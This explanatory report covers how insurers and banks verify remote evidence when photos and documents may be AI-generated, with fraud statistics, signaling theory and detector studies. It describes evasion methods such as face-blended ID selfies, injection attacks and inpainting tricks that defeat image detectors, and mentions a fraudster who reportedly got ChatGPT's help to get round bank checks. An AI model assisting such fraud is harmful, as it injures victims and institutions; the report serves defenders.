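# Designing verification that stays sound when any submitted evidence may be synthetic

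## What is being verified, and what makes a check sound?

Remote verification means deciding whether a person's claim is true from material they send over a network. An insurer does this when it pays for a dented car based on photographs, and a bank does it when it opens an account for a customer no employee has met. Much ordinary business now works this way. Debevoise's *Use of AI-Generated Images for Fake Insurance Claims and Other Frauds* (2026), a law firm briefing, lists people who prove their identity with a photo of a passport, banks that process cheques from images, and employers who reimburse expenses from pictures of receipts. In each case, the institution never handles the object itself, and the person who supplies the picture stands to gain if the institution accepts it.

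Relying on submitted evidence worked reasonably well when a convincing fake took skill or money. Generative AI (software that produces images, text, audio or video from a short instruction) has made such fakes easy and cheap to produce. The cautious assumption now is that any photograph, document or recording may be *synthetic evidence*, meaning that AI made or altered it. Whether an institution can still keep out false claims under that assumption, and how much doing so burdens honest people, depends first on what the institution is trying to establish.

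### A dented car and a new bank account

Suppose a driver comes back to a parked car with a crushed door, reports it to the insurer, and sends three photographs and a garage's invoice for £1,800. Some insurers need very little more. In Zurich's *Guidance for a motor insurance claim*, which is for organisations that insure vehicles, the company promises to pay on the day it receives an estimate or invoice below £2,500, provided it also has the claimant's details and an account of the incident. (The offer excludes total losses, fires and thefts.) Claims handling, the steps from report to payment, then looks roughly like this:

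| Step | What reaches the insurer | What the insurer infers |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Name, policy number, vehicle details, an account of the collision | This person holds a policy that covers this car and this kind of loss |
| Photographs | Image files | A camera recorded a real scene; the car in it is the insured one; the damage dates from the reported collision |
| Invoice | A document under a garage's name | The garage exists, it issued the document, and it did the work at that price |
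| Assessment | Nothing new | The damage fits the account, and the repair fits the damage |
| Payment | Nothing new | Any doubt that remains would cost more to settle than to ignore |

Only one inference from the photographs, that they show a real scene, is about the images themselves. The others link the images to a particular car and day, which the pixels alone seldom establish.

Insurers differ in how soon somebody other than the claimant looks at the car. At MPI, the public motor insurer in the Canadian province of Manitoba, an estimator writes a preliminary report from an in-person inspection or from the claimant's photos. The repair shop then examines the car thoroughly, which could expose a forged photograph, and the estimator reviews any further damage the shop notes. An adjuster, who assesses claims for the insurer, may also inspect the damage, read police reports and talk to witnesses,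 according to the Texas Department of Insurance's *Working with an insurance adjuster*. A Texas insurer must decide within 15 business days of getting the information it needs, according to the department's *Steps to getting your insurance claim paid*.

The bank uses remote identity proofing to establish over a network that an applicant is the real person they claim to be. The applicant photographs a driving licence and takes a selfie. *Identity Proofing Overview*, from the US standards agency NIST, divides the work into resolution, validation and verification. In resolution, the bank collects the licence and details such as name, date of birth and address, and infers that they identify a single real person.

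Validation checks the document and the details on it. The bank examines the licence and infers that it is authentic (nobody forged or altered it), accurate (the information on it is correct) and valid (it has not expired, or falls within the period the bank accepts). A licence can have some of these properties without the others, as when a forged licence carries correct data or a genuine one carries an old address. The bank also compares the details with an authoritative source, such as the agency that issued the licence, or with a credible source whose data traces back to one. If they match, it infers that the identity exists outside the paperwork.

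To verify the applicant, software or a trained employee compares the selfie with the portrait. The bank infers from a match that the person holding the phone is the person the agency issued the licence to. If every check succeeds, the bank opens the account and sends a notice to an address it has validated.

Even a perfect identity check establishes only who the applicant is. Whether that person is entitled to a service is a separate question that NIST's guidelines do not cover. Banks also have a legal duty, known as KYC (know your customer), to assess the risk a customer poses, and a correctly identified customer can still lie about where their money comes from.

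### Synthetic is not the same as false

People who worry about AI forgery tend to merge three separate questions: whether AI made or altered the file, whether the file records a real scene, and whether the claim is true. The motor claim shows that the answers can vary independently.

| What the claimant sends | AI made or altered it? | Records a real scene? | Claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the damaged car, which AI has sharpened | Yes | Yes | Yes |
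| Untouched photo of somebody else's damaged car | No | Yes | No |
| Untouched photo of the right car, with a dent older than the policy | No | Yes | No |
| Photo of a scratch, which AI has turned into a crushed door | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| AI picture of real damage that the claimant repaired before photographing it | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI picture of damage that never happened | Yes | No | No |

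A perfect AI detector would answer only the first question. An insurer that refused every file the detector flagged would turn away the driver with the sharpened photo and pay the one who photographed a neighbour's car. Fraud without AI-generated content is not unusual. Persona, a company that sells identity checks, found such content in only about one in four of the fraudulent selfies in its report for the first half of 2026, though a vendor can count only the frauds it catches. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* accordingly has no separate threat category for AI. Its controls address particular frauds, such as forged documents, that attackers may carry out or multiply with AI tools.

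The claim that turned a scratch into a crushed door is difficult for a different reason, because part of it is honest. Many property policies let an insurer void cover entirely over an intentional misrepresentation, but Debevoise reports that carriers often pay the undisputed amount and deny the inflated part when they can't definitively prove fraud. Verifying a claim can therefore mean determining how much of the claimed amount is valid.

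A file's origin is still a clue to whether the claim is true, but the strength of that clue depends on how other people behave. Signs of editing are a reason for suspicion if honest claimants almost never edit their photographs and fraudsters usually do, but they mean very little if half of all phone users tidy their pictures with AI.

### How forgeries get in

An attacker can submit a forgery in three ways, which differ in how much of the capture the institution controls. With an uploaded file, the institution controls none of it. The claimant chooses an image or PDF, and the institution can examine only that file. In a *presentation attack*, the institution's app opens a genuine camera and the attacker shows it a fake, such as a mask, a printout or a screen. In an *injection attack*, the attacker replaces the camera's output with other media before it reaches the verifier.

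*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, distinguishes presentation from injection by whether physical capture takes place. Many forensic methods assume that it does. They look for paper texture, signs of a re-photographed screen, or sensor traces, and injected media can bypass all of those assumptions. The form of capture also limits what an examiner can find. A high-resolution scan preserves a document's fine structure but doesn't record movement. A phone capture contains sensor traces, but its lighting and angles are uncontrolled. Reading a document's chip gives cryptographic assurance, but many remote services cannot do it.

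Standards bodies divide the problem in the same way. In the talk *Injection attack*, Carta (2025), editor of the European specification on the subject, assigns presentation attacks to ISO/IEC 30107 and injection attacks to CEN/TS 18099, which appeared only in November 2024. Good results in *liveness detection* (testing whether a live person is in front of the camera) under ISO/IEC 30107 are therefore no evidence that a product resists injection, so a buyer has to ask about both.

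Fraudsters also differ in whether they impersonate a real person or invent one. An impersonator uses a real person's details, perhaps from a stolen licence. These match the agency's records, so validation succeeds and does little to stop the fraud if nobody has reported the theft. The impersonator's face, however, may not match the portrait. A fraudster who invents a person can put their own portrait on a forged licence. Even an accurate face comparison will then find a match, but the agency will have no record of the invented person. The notice that the bank posts to a validated address may alert the victim of an impersonation, but there is no such victim when the person is invented.

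Inventing a person is usually called "synthetic identity fraud", a confusing name here because the fraud needs no AI. NIST gives the example of someone opening a credit card under a fake name to build up a credit file. It also lists a simpler fraud, in which a real person using their real name claims a false fact, such as residence in a state that pays a benefit. Most false motor claims are presumably of this kind, with a real policyholder giving a false account. The distinction between impersonating and inventing also applies to the invoice. A forger can use a real garage's letterhead, which a call to the garage would expose, or invent a garage, which checking a business register would expose.

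### Soundness and the two kinds of error

A check is *sound* if, under stated assumptions, a false claim has at most a stated probability of passing, whatever the submitter fabricates. Some false claims will still pass, but the stated probability limits how many, say to one in a hundred. Soundness is a worst-case property, so this limit has to hold even against forgeries that nobody has made yet. It is guaranteed only while the assumptions hold, for example that the insurer found the garage's number in a public register, not on the invoice, or that nobody has extracted the key from this phone.

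Institutions can measure only error rates, which are weaker than soundness. The *false acceptance rate* is the share of fraudulent submissions that a check passes, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of genuine submissions that it refuses. If a detector passed 2% of last year's fakes, its false acceptance rate of 2% is an average over what attackers happened to try, and the rate could be higher against next year's software. In live use, the measured rate is probably also too low, because an insurer can count only the frauds it later discovers.

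A check that rejects everyone is sound but useless, so a claim of soundness means little without the false rejection rate. Debevoise warns insurers that in trying to detect fabricated images, they may badly delay or wrongly deny legitimate claims.

The ceiling also has to apply to the whole claim, not just to a single attempt. If a check passes a forgery 1% of the time and an attacker can make a hundred independent attempts, there is about a 63% chance that at least one forgery will pass.

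### What a photograph is worth

How far a piece of evidence should move the insurer depends on its *likelihood ratio*: how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Here "odds" means the number of true claims for each false one, before the insurer sees the evidence (prior) and after (posterior).

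In an illustration with invented numbers, an insurer receives 10,000 claims, of which 9,500 are honest and 500 are fraudulent, so the prior odds that a claim is honest are 19 to 1. A convincing photograph accompanies 95% of the honest claims and 10% of the fraudulent ones. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5, and the posterior odds are 19 × 9.5 = 180.5 to 1. Counting the claims gives the same answer, since 9,025 honest claims and 50 fraudulent ones come with a convincing photograph. Fraud makes up about 0.55% of those claims, compared with 5% of all claims, so the photograph cuts the insurer's exposure by a factor of nine.

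Now let the fraudsters improve while everything else stays put.

| Fraudulent claims with a convincing photo | Likelihood ratio | Fraud among claims with one | Fraud among claims without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.5 | 0.55% | 48.6% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.7% | 34.5% |
| 95% | 1 | 5% | 5% |

At 95% the ratio is 1, and the insurer learns nothing from the photograph. Its procedure has not changed and honest drivers send the same pictures, so an employee looking through the files might notice no difference. The earlier ratio of 9.5 depended on what liars were able to produce, not on photographs themselves.

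The right-hand column is easier to overlook. When forging was hard, a missing photograph was the stronger clue, since nearly half of the claims without one were false. The rest came from honest people, so treating absence as suspicious also cast suspicion on them. That clue disappears too when forging is easy. The ratio can even drop below 1 if an insurer demands ever tidier photographs, with fixed angles and even lighting, because image generators may meet these requirements more reliably than drivers standing in the rain.

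Soundness sets a minimum for the likelihood ratio of a pass, which for a pass-or-fail check is (1 − false rejection rate) / false acceptance rate. If a check refuses 5% of honest claims and a false claim can pass with a probability of at most 1%, the ratio is at least 95, and no advance in forgery can push it below that while the assumptions hold. The share of accepted claims that are fraudulent still depends on the share of submitted claims that are false. If a fraud ring flooded the insurer until half of all claims were false, a ratio of 95 would leave about 1% of accepted claims fraudulent, compared with 0.06% at the original mix.

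### Why evidence ever informs

The gap between 95% and 10% needs explaining, since nothing stops a liar from trying. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gave what became the standard account, using the case of hiring. An employer cannot observe applicants' productivity but can observe their education. In Spence's numerical example, Group I workers produce 1 and Group II workers produce 2. Education to level *y* costs a Group I worker *y* and a Group II worker only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with education of at least *y*\* and 1 to everyone else.

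A Group I worker does better without education if 1 > 2 − *y*\*, that is, if *y*\* is above 1. A Group II worker does better with it if 2 − *y*\*/2 > 1, that is, if *y*\* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the groups perfectly, although education in this example raises nobody's output. If Group I's cost also fell to *y*/2, keeping Group I out would take a threshold above 2 and bringing Group II in would take one below 2, so no threshold could do both. This illustrates Spence's critical assumption that a signal separates people only if it costs more to those who lack the quality in question.

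Spence's model applies to motor claims if the hidden trait is the truth of the claim rather than a worker's productivity. Evidence separates honest claimants from liars when producing it costs an honest claimant less than the payout is worth and costs a liar more. Spence counts time and psychic costs as well as money, and the risk of prosecution should be included too. An honest driver spends five minutes walking round the car, while a liar, who once had to find a matching wreck or pay a skilled retoucher, can now fake the evidence in about the same time. A check that is too much trouble to defeat for a £500 payout may be worth defeating for £50,000.

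Asking for more of the same evidence is usually a bad response to synthetic submissions. In Spence's model, a higher threshold hurts Group II, the people the signal is supposed to help, and leaves Group I no better or worse off. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) extends the theory to applicants who can buy AI help. It separates an "artifact" such as a written application, which AI can help to produce, from a "hard signal" such as a supervised work trial, where AI helps less. When imitation gets easier, able applicants must produce more of the artifact to stand out, and the extra effort can exceed what AI saves them, even if employers can still tell everyone apart. This is a theorem about a stylised market, not a measurement of insurance, but an insurer that asks for ten photographs where three used to be enough imposes the same kind of burden.

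The best evidence that this happens in practice comes from hiring. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for tasks with a short written proposal. Before language models spread, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26 (bids ran from $30 to $250). Afterwards, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the hired worker would finish the job. In a simulation where proposals carry no information, employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

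Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used data from the same platform and found that the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks fell by 52% after an AI writing tool was introduced. The drop was larger among experienced employers. The parallel with fraud is loose because a tailored letter is not a lie, but the mechanism is the one Spence described. The tool narrowed the gap in effort between strong and weak applicants, so a tailored letter became weaker evidence of ability. Employers turned instead to work histories, which a writing tool cannot supply.

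An insurer or bank can likewise rely on things that remain harder for a liar than for an honest person. Forgery detection searches a file for traces of generation or editing, so a liar needs a fake that has none. A live challenge, or challenge-response, asks for something unpredictable and gives a liar only moments to fabricate it. Debevoise suggests, for example, that an adjuster direct panning and zooming over video. Device attestation is a signed statement from a phone's protected hardware about the device, its software or its keys, so a liar must defeat the hardware as well as fool the viewer. An out-of-band check confirms a fact through a source or channel that the submitter did not supply. For example, the insurer might ring the garage on a number from a public register. Statistical fraud models compare each claim with thousands of others and can expose patterns that nobody could see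 in a single file, such as the same invoice layout behind forty unrelated claimants.

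## How much of the evidence reaching insurers and banks is forged?

A photograph's likelihood ratio depends on how often dishonest claimants send convincing fakes, so an insurer would like to know how many fakes it receives. Most published figures measure other things, such as detected fraud, the number of people who said they might cheat, or growth from an undisclosed starting point.

### What insurers count

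The British insurer Aviva found more than 18,400 suspect claims worth £233m in 2025, a record. Some of the increase may only reflect Aviva's purchase of Direct Line that July, because the total includes the Direct Line brands for the first time. The total also covers every kind of suspected fraud, including staged crashes and inflated injuries. Aviva says it is seeing "a growing number" of claims with AI-generated images and manipulated documents, mainly in motor insurance, but doesn't say how many.

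People retelling the figures can easily miss that gap. For example, OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva*, a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes the whole sum of more than £230m to AI tools.

The Association of British Insurers (ABI), which does not sell detection software, reports that insurers uncovered over 98,400 fraud-related claims worth £1.16bn in 2024, up from 88,100 worth £1.14bn in 2023. The number of claims rose 12% but their value only 2%, so the average detected fraud fell from about £12,900 to £11,800. Exaggerated losses were the most common type, at £466m, according to *UK industry on offensive as fraud costs climb*. The ABI breaks these totals down by type of fraud and line of insurance, but not by whether AI was involved.

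Comparing insurers doesn't help much either, because they count fraud differently. *Allianz UK flags sharp rise in insurance fraud* (Recamara, 2026) reports that Allianz UK identified more than 34,200 suspected fraud cases in 2025 and prevented almost £174m in losses. That is nearly twice as many cases as Aviva reported, but a smaller sum. Allianz's savings cover policy activity as well as claims, while Aviva separately counts the 105,000 fraudulent applications it stopped.

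Verisk, an insurance data company, surveyed 1,000 US consumers and 300 claims professionals between December 2025 and January 2026. Claims Journal's *Study Shows Consumer Willingness to Edit Claim Images* reports that 36% of consumers would consider editing a claim photo or document, which Verisk's *State of Insurance Fraud Study* describes as a "small, rule-bending edit". Only 13% thought it acceptable to create a photo of damage that never happened. These figures measure attitudes, not the share of claims that are forged, since people who would consider an edit may never make one, and others may not admit to it.

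Among the insurers, 99% had encountered manipulated or AI-altered material. Someone who had seen only one doctored receipt in their career could answer yes, so this result is compatible with almost any rate of forgery.

### What identity-check companies count

Companies that sell identity checks are better placed to calculate a fraud rate because they know how many checks they run, and some publish their rates. Entrust's *2027 Identity Fraud Report*, which covers the year to August 2026, puts document fraud at 2.5%, down from 3.1% a year earlier and the lowest in the company's eight years of reports. Sumsub, a competitor, reports an overall identity fraud rate of 2.0% in 2023, 2.6% in 2024 and 2.2% in 2025. TransUnion, a credit agency, suspected digital fraud in 8.3% of attempts to create an account in 2025 (*H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report*, 2026). The three companies have different customers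 and define fraud differently, so the gap between 2.2% and 8.3% doesn't mean that any of them is wrong.

AI accounts for only part of this fraud. Physical counterfeits, such as printed cards, made up 61% of the document fraud Entrust found. Its detections of deepfakes (realistic AI-made or AI-altered images, video or audio of people) rose 165%. Both figures can be true if deepfakes started from a low level.

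Headline growth rates are much less informative, because a percentage rise doesn't show how many attacks there were. *Industrialized AI deception drives 1,151% surge in iOS-targeted injection attacks* (2026), from the face verification vendor iProov, reports that injection attacks on Apple's mobile devices rose 741% in 2025. That could be a rise from 100 attacks to 841 or from 100,000 to 841,000. The 1,151% in the title, which compares the second half of 2025 with the second half of 2024, has the same problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI and Deepfake-Powered Fraud Skyrockets Amid Identity Fraud Stagnation* (2025) repeated Sumsub's figure of a 2,100% rise in deepfake attacks in the Maldives, which could mean an increase from one attack to 22.

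The number of injection attacks Entrust detected grew 224%, but the rate grew only 40%. If both figures rest on the same pool of checks, the pool must have grown to about 2.3 times its earlier size (3.24 / 1.40), and much of the increase in attacks came from Entrust running more checks. Entrust also says a significant share of injected material is genuine photos, videos or documents that the attacker has no right to use, so not every injection is an AI forgery.

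Figures for forgery's share of fraud can mislead too. Biometric Update's *Protect every layer of identity to thwart deepfake injection attacks*, an article on Entrust's previous annual report, puts digital forgeries at 35% of document fraud, up from "a 29 percent average in 2024". But Entrust's newer report shows the share falling from 57.5% in 2024 to 34.8% in 2025. The 29% matches the average of the newer report's figures for 2022, 2023 and 2024 (13.6%, 16.7% and 57.5%). Somebody probably compared a single year with a three-year average, which made a fall look like a rise.

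I would be similarly careful with one of Entrust's main findings, that medium-sophistication forgeries rose from about 2% of document fraud to 39% in a year.

 A change that large in twelve months could come from how Entrust grades forgeries as much as from how criminals make them.

### Why detected fraud can rise when fraud doesn't

Leaving false alarms aside, the number of fakes an institution reports is a product of three quantities:

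fakes detected = submissions checked × share that are fake × share of fakes caught

Institutions publish the number of forgeries they detect and usually know how many submissions they receive. Nobody can work out what share of those submissions is forged without also knowing what share of forgeries is detected.

A change in the number of forgeries an insurer detects may not reflect a change in the number it receives. In a hypothetical example, an insurer receives 100,000 claims, 2% of which contain a forged photograph. If it catches a fifth of those 2,000 forgeries, it reports 400. Better software that catches two fifths would double the reported count to 800, even though the number of forgeries stayed the same. If forgeries instead doubled to 4,000 but became so much harder to detect that the insurer caught only a tenth, it would still report 400.

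Something like the first case happened at Ecclesiastical, a specialist insurer. Insurance Times reports that it raised its fraud detection rate from 8.3% to 13.8% in a year and credited staff training. Entrust's falling document fraud rate could mean either that there were fewer forgeries or that more went undetected.

False alarms inflate counts of forged evidence. If one selfie in 1,000 is a deepfake and a detector wrongly flags 1% of genuine selfies, about ten of every eleven flagged selfies are genuine, even if the detector catches every fake. In the Verisk survey, 38% of insurers said their tools miss too many altered images and documents, and 35% reported false positives.

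### Three frauds in detail

Court and police cases show what successful frauds involved, though they can't be used to estimate how much evidence is forged. The best documented case here involves the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, whose app asked new customers for a photo of an identity document and a selfie. According to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs* (2026), prosecutors said a man had opened 46 accounts in other people's names. Some of the identity documents came from social media, and others came from people who answered an advert for a flat in Amsterdam and sent copies when asked.

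The man paired these documents with doctored images of his own face. *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, a blog post by Brightside, which sells security training, says that he blended his features with each victim's ID photo so that the selfie resembled the photo closely enough to pass the bank's software. Public reports don't establish whether he uploaded the images or injected them.

The scheme was discovered after one application combined a woman's identity document with a selfie of a man. Brightside says a human reviewer noticed the mismatch. The bank investigated and found the other accounts. In court, the man denied knowing about the deepfakes. He said he had photographed himself for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that someone else had taken over his computer remotely and generated the images.

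By the verdict in June 2026, the count was 47 accounts, opened over several months and used partly for bank-helpdesk fraud, in which callers pose as bank staff (Drimble, *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers*, 2026). The Amsterdam court sentenced the man to two and a half years in prison, six months of it suspended. He must also pay the bank just over €13,000 (Drimble, *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes*, 2026).

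He may not have worked alone. Omroep Flevoland's *Almeerder (38) langer vast voor oplichting bank* describes the arrest of a second man on 28 October in what appears to be the same case, though the broadcaster doesn't name the bank. Dozens of forgeries went unnoticed until one clumsy application exposed them all, so a chart of detected deepfakes would show nothing for months and then a spike.

Hong Kong police arrested eight people in April 2025 over a similar fraud. iProov (2026) reports that the group used 21 stolen identity cards to apply for 44 bank accounts, and that roughly 30 of the applications succeeded. That success rate of about two in three covers only one ring, which police eventually caught. The group merged their own faces with the photos from the stolen cards. With this method, the forgery is in the document, and the person taking the selfie can be real and present.

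Aviva describes an older kind of fraud, in which a deliberate collision led to inflated injury and car-hire claims worth £470,000. Video evidence showed that none of the witnesses who appeared in court had been at the scene, and the case collapsed. Two sisters were convicted of conspiracy to defraud. The fraudsters needed a real crash and several people willing to lie in court, any of whom could have given them away.

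### What cheap forgery changes

Making a fake identity used to take hours of expert work, and now takes one image or a text prompt, as ASIS International (2026) summarises a vendor's findings. A lower cost per attempt makes poor odds acceptable. If an attempt costs €100 and an open account is worth €500 to a criminal, at least one attempt in five has to succeed. At €1 an attempt, one in 500 is enough. (These prices are invented.)

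Cheap tools also tempt people who would never stage a crash. Someone with a real policy and a real loss has already done most of what a false claim requires, and only has to make the damage look worse. Let *L* be the genuine loss, *g* the amount added, *c* the cost of the forgery and *d* the chance that the insurer catches it and rejects the whole claim. Leaving aside conscience and prosecution, exaggeration pays if

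(1 − *d*)(*L* + *g*) − *c* > *L*, which means *d* < (*g* − *c*) / (*L* + *g*).

Suppose the driver with the £1,800 repair adds £600 to his claim and loses the whole claim if caught. If a retoucher charges £300, the exaggeration pays only while the chance of being caught is below 12.5%. If the forgery is free, it pays up to 25%, so the insurer must catch twice the share of forgeries to deter him. Debevoise found that when carriers can't prove fraud, they often strike out only the inflated part. In that case, a free forgery pays at any detection rate below 100%.

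Aviva's figures on this point, which exclude Direct Line, are consistent with the idea but don't prove it. Detected home insurance fraud rose 15% in 2025, often hidden inside otherwise legitimate claims, and motor fraudsters moved from staged collisions towards exaggeration. But Aviva also mentions people who inflate claims for a living and cost pressures on households, and either could increase fraud without the use of image generators.

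Organised criminals gain more from reuse, because once they have learned how a bank's check works, each further account takes little extra effort. Brightside says the man in the ABN AMRO case asked ChatGPT how banks verify identity and how to get round those checks, then made the images with separate face-swap tools. It also cites reporting that sellers on roughly two dozen Telegram channels offer stolen biometric data, deepfake generators and virtual-camera software.

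The other costs of committing fraud have fallen less than the cost of forgery. The ABN AMRO fraud still needed genuine identity documents, bank cards that arrived by post, and people to telephone the victims. This may partly explain why measured fraud rates have not risen to match the fall in the cost of forgery.

### How far the numbers go

AI-assisted forgeries made up 2% of the fake identity documents Sumsub detected in 2025, up from virtually none the year before, according to Fintech News. Sumsub's overall fraud rate was 2.2%, so even if every fraud involved a fake document, it recognised AI forgeries in at most about 0.044% of checks, or one in 2,300. Nobody outside the company knows what share of AI forgeries it catches, but if it caught only one in ten, the true figure could be as high as 0.44%.

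AI is much more common in fake faces. Entrust's previous report attributed one in five biometric fraud attempts to deepfakes, and Persona found AI-generated content in one in four fraudulent selfies. Both figures are shares of detected fraud, and most applicants are not fraudsters.

We can be more confident that forgery is increasing than about how common it is. Police forces as well as vendors report growth. Keesing Technologies' *Beyond frictionless KYC* cites a March 2026 assessment in which INTERPOL's member countries reported more AI-facilitated synthetic identity fraud. For insurance claims, even a rough calculation like Sumsub's isn't possible, because the figures from Aviva, Allianz and the ABI include neither the number of AI forgeries nor the share of all claims that contain one.

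An insurer could estimate what share of its paid claims involve AI forgery by choosing a random sample and, for each claim, inspecting the car and calling the garage. If it found no AI forgery in 3,000 claims, it could be 95% confident that the true share was below about 0.1% (the "rule of three", 3/*n*), provided the investigators would have recognised a forgery. None of the figures above comes from such an audit. An audit's result would apply only to one insurer in one period, and a single ring like the one in Hong Kong could make it out of date within weeks.

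## Can people or software recognise forged evidence?

An audit of paid claims works only if the investigators can recognise a forgery, and the fraud counts that Aviva, Entrust and Sumsub publish depend on the same ability. Forensic detection needs only the submitted file, so an institution can run it on everything it receives without asking the claimant to do more.

### What examiners look for

A camera and an image generator produce fine detail differently. A camera's sensor adds faint random noise and a fixed pattern specific to that device. Many generators build a picture from a smaller internal representation, and enlarging it leaves regularities that a sensor wouldn't. Detection software learns such differences from labelled examples. People who look carefully can spot other clues, such as a shadow that falls the wrong way or an account number that changes between pages.

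| Trace | What gives a forgery away | What removes the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Generator patterns | Regularities in fine detail | Photographing a screen or printout; for some detectors, resending the file; a new generator with different patterns |
| Noise and compression | A region whose noise or JPEG blocks don't match the rest | Resizing and recompression |
| Metadata | A date, device or editing program that doesn't fit the story | Resaving or a screenshot; anyone can also rewrite it |
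| Layout and fonts | Departures from the issuer's template | Editing a genuine document instead of drawing a new one |
| Lighting and geometry | Impossible shadows, reflections or perspective | A better generator; copying the file makes little difference |
| Contradictions between items | Names, numbers or dates that disagree | Consistent editing; copying the file makes no difference |

In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well 17 detectors caught AI-generated images after the files had been shared or re-digitised. They sent 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-generated images through services such as WhatsApp and Telegram, between two and six times each. Separately, they re-digitised every image by scanning or photographing a printout, or by photographing a screen or projection. Of the 17 detectors, 14 caught fewer fakes after the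 images had been sent, and 16 caught fewer after re-digitisation.

The losses varied widely between detectors. One called SAFE lost 97 percentage points when the images were sent. Another, DIRE, was unaffected by sending, but it caught only 1.4% of the re-digitised fakes, compared with 90% of the originals. It still classified 99% of re-digitised real images correctly, because it labelled almost everything real. An insurer that monitored only complaints from honest customers would not notice this failure. AIDE, which also uses an image's content and context, started lower but fell only from 79% to 76%.

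A photograph of a screen can show moiré, a wavy interference pattern. But moiré shows only that someone photographed a screen, which an honest claimant might do with an emailed invoice.

### New generators and documents

Detectors also go out of date. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in disputes, including damaged cars, spoiled food and receipts, and had six recent generators imitate each one. Of three published detectors run on the 1,200 imitations, the best caught 9.2%, another caught 1.2%, and the third caught none.

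A newer detector can do far better. *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) reports 95.77% accuracy on a test of images from GPT-Image-2, a generator whose cleaner output makes older detectors less reliable. So the newest fakes can still be detected. But an insurer doesn't know which generator a claimant used, and it learns how well its detector works on a new generator only after the forgeries have started to arrive.

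Most of the better detectors do worse on documents than on photographs. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, adjusted six detectors so that each wrongly flagged 5% of real images. At that setting, the best caught about 73% of AI-generated versions of ordinary photographs but only 59% of AI-generated documents. Much of a document is blank paper, which holds little evidence of AI generation, and the clearest traces were in areas dense with text. Detectors commonly examine only a crop from the centre of an image, which may miss those areas on a receipt.

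Sources disagree somewhat about how good AI-made identity documents are. Vinogradov (2026) tested several publicly available generators in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* and concluded that they imitate the look of a document but not its structural and forensic details, so people may be overestimating the risk. Those flaws help an examiner who has a good scan and time to study it, but a remote check of a phone photograph is easier to pass. The survey *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* describes OnlyFake, an underground site that sold fake passports and licences for about $15 each that could pass KYC checks on major platforms. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000. The survey also tested publicly available detection models on synthetic ID cards they had not seen before, and even the strongest accepted more than a quarter of them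 as genuine at a security-oriented setting.

### Damage painted into a real photograph

Most of the tests above use images generated entirely by AI. A driver who wants to turn a scratch into a crushed door would more likely start with a real photograph of the car and ask an editing tool to repaint the door, a technique called inpainting. Detectors had appeared to handle inpainting well. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) investigated what the detectors were responding to.

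Many inpainting tools use an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a compact form and then expand it again. The tool repaints the chosen region in the compact form, but the expansion step redraws the whole picture. Write a photograph as *x* = *s* + *n*, where *s* is the scene and *n* is sensor noise. An autoencoder trained to minimise squared error tends to return the average of all the photographs that share a compact form *z*, and since the noise is random it mostly averages out:

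E[*x* | *z*] ≈ *s*

As a result, even the unedited parts of the picture lose some of their finest detail. A detector can flag the image from that loss without examining the repainted door.

To test this, the researchers copied the original pixels back everywhere outside the edit. If *M* is 1 inside the edited region and 0 elsewhere, then

exchanged image = *M* × inpainted image + (1 − *M*) × original image.

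The fake content is unchanged. The dataset has 90,000 images in 30,000 matched triplets, each with a real photograph, a standard inpainted version and an exchanged version. The median edit covers about 4% of the picture. Street scenes make up about 40% of the set, and the rest shows faces, rooms and miscellaneous subjects.

| Detector | Accuracy, standard edits | Accuracy, exchanged | Edits caught, standard | Edits caught, exchanged |
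|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hive (commercial) | 91.4% | 54.8% | 83.4% | 10.2% |
| Sightengine (commercial) | 92.6% | 55.5% | 86.2% | 12.0% |
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% | 89.0% | 11.4% |
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% | 97.9% | 19.5% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% | 97.5% | 64.9% |

Half the images in each comparison are real, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Each commercial service judged 1,000 images. B-Free is less of an exception than it looks, because its accuracy fell to 56% on exchanged images whose edit covered a fifth of the picture or less, and these made up three quarters of the exchanged images.

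The researchers varied the processing and the fake content separately to test whether the copying had confused the detectors by producing an odd kind of image. They found that the detector Corvi2023 was recognising the processing. It flagged 1% of untouched photographs, but 91% of photographs that had passed through the autoencoder with no other change. When they took a standard edit and put the real content back into the edited region, leaving no fake content in the picture, it still flagged 88%.

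A motor insurer could therefore miss a forged photograph or flag an honest one. Someone who paints a dent onto a photograph of their own car submits a file that is almost entirely genuine, with the right number plate, the right street and image noise from the right phone. They don't need to know anything about autoencoders, because popular tools, including Photoshop's Generative Fill, can already preserve the original background. An honest driver's photograph could be flagged despite having no false content, if a phone app tidied it up with a similar autoencoder.

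Retraining helps only a little. The best model the researchers trained on exchanged images reached 75.3% accuracy on them. A model trained on an equal mix of standard and exchanged edits reached 58.6% on edits from a tool absent from its training data.

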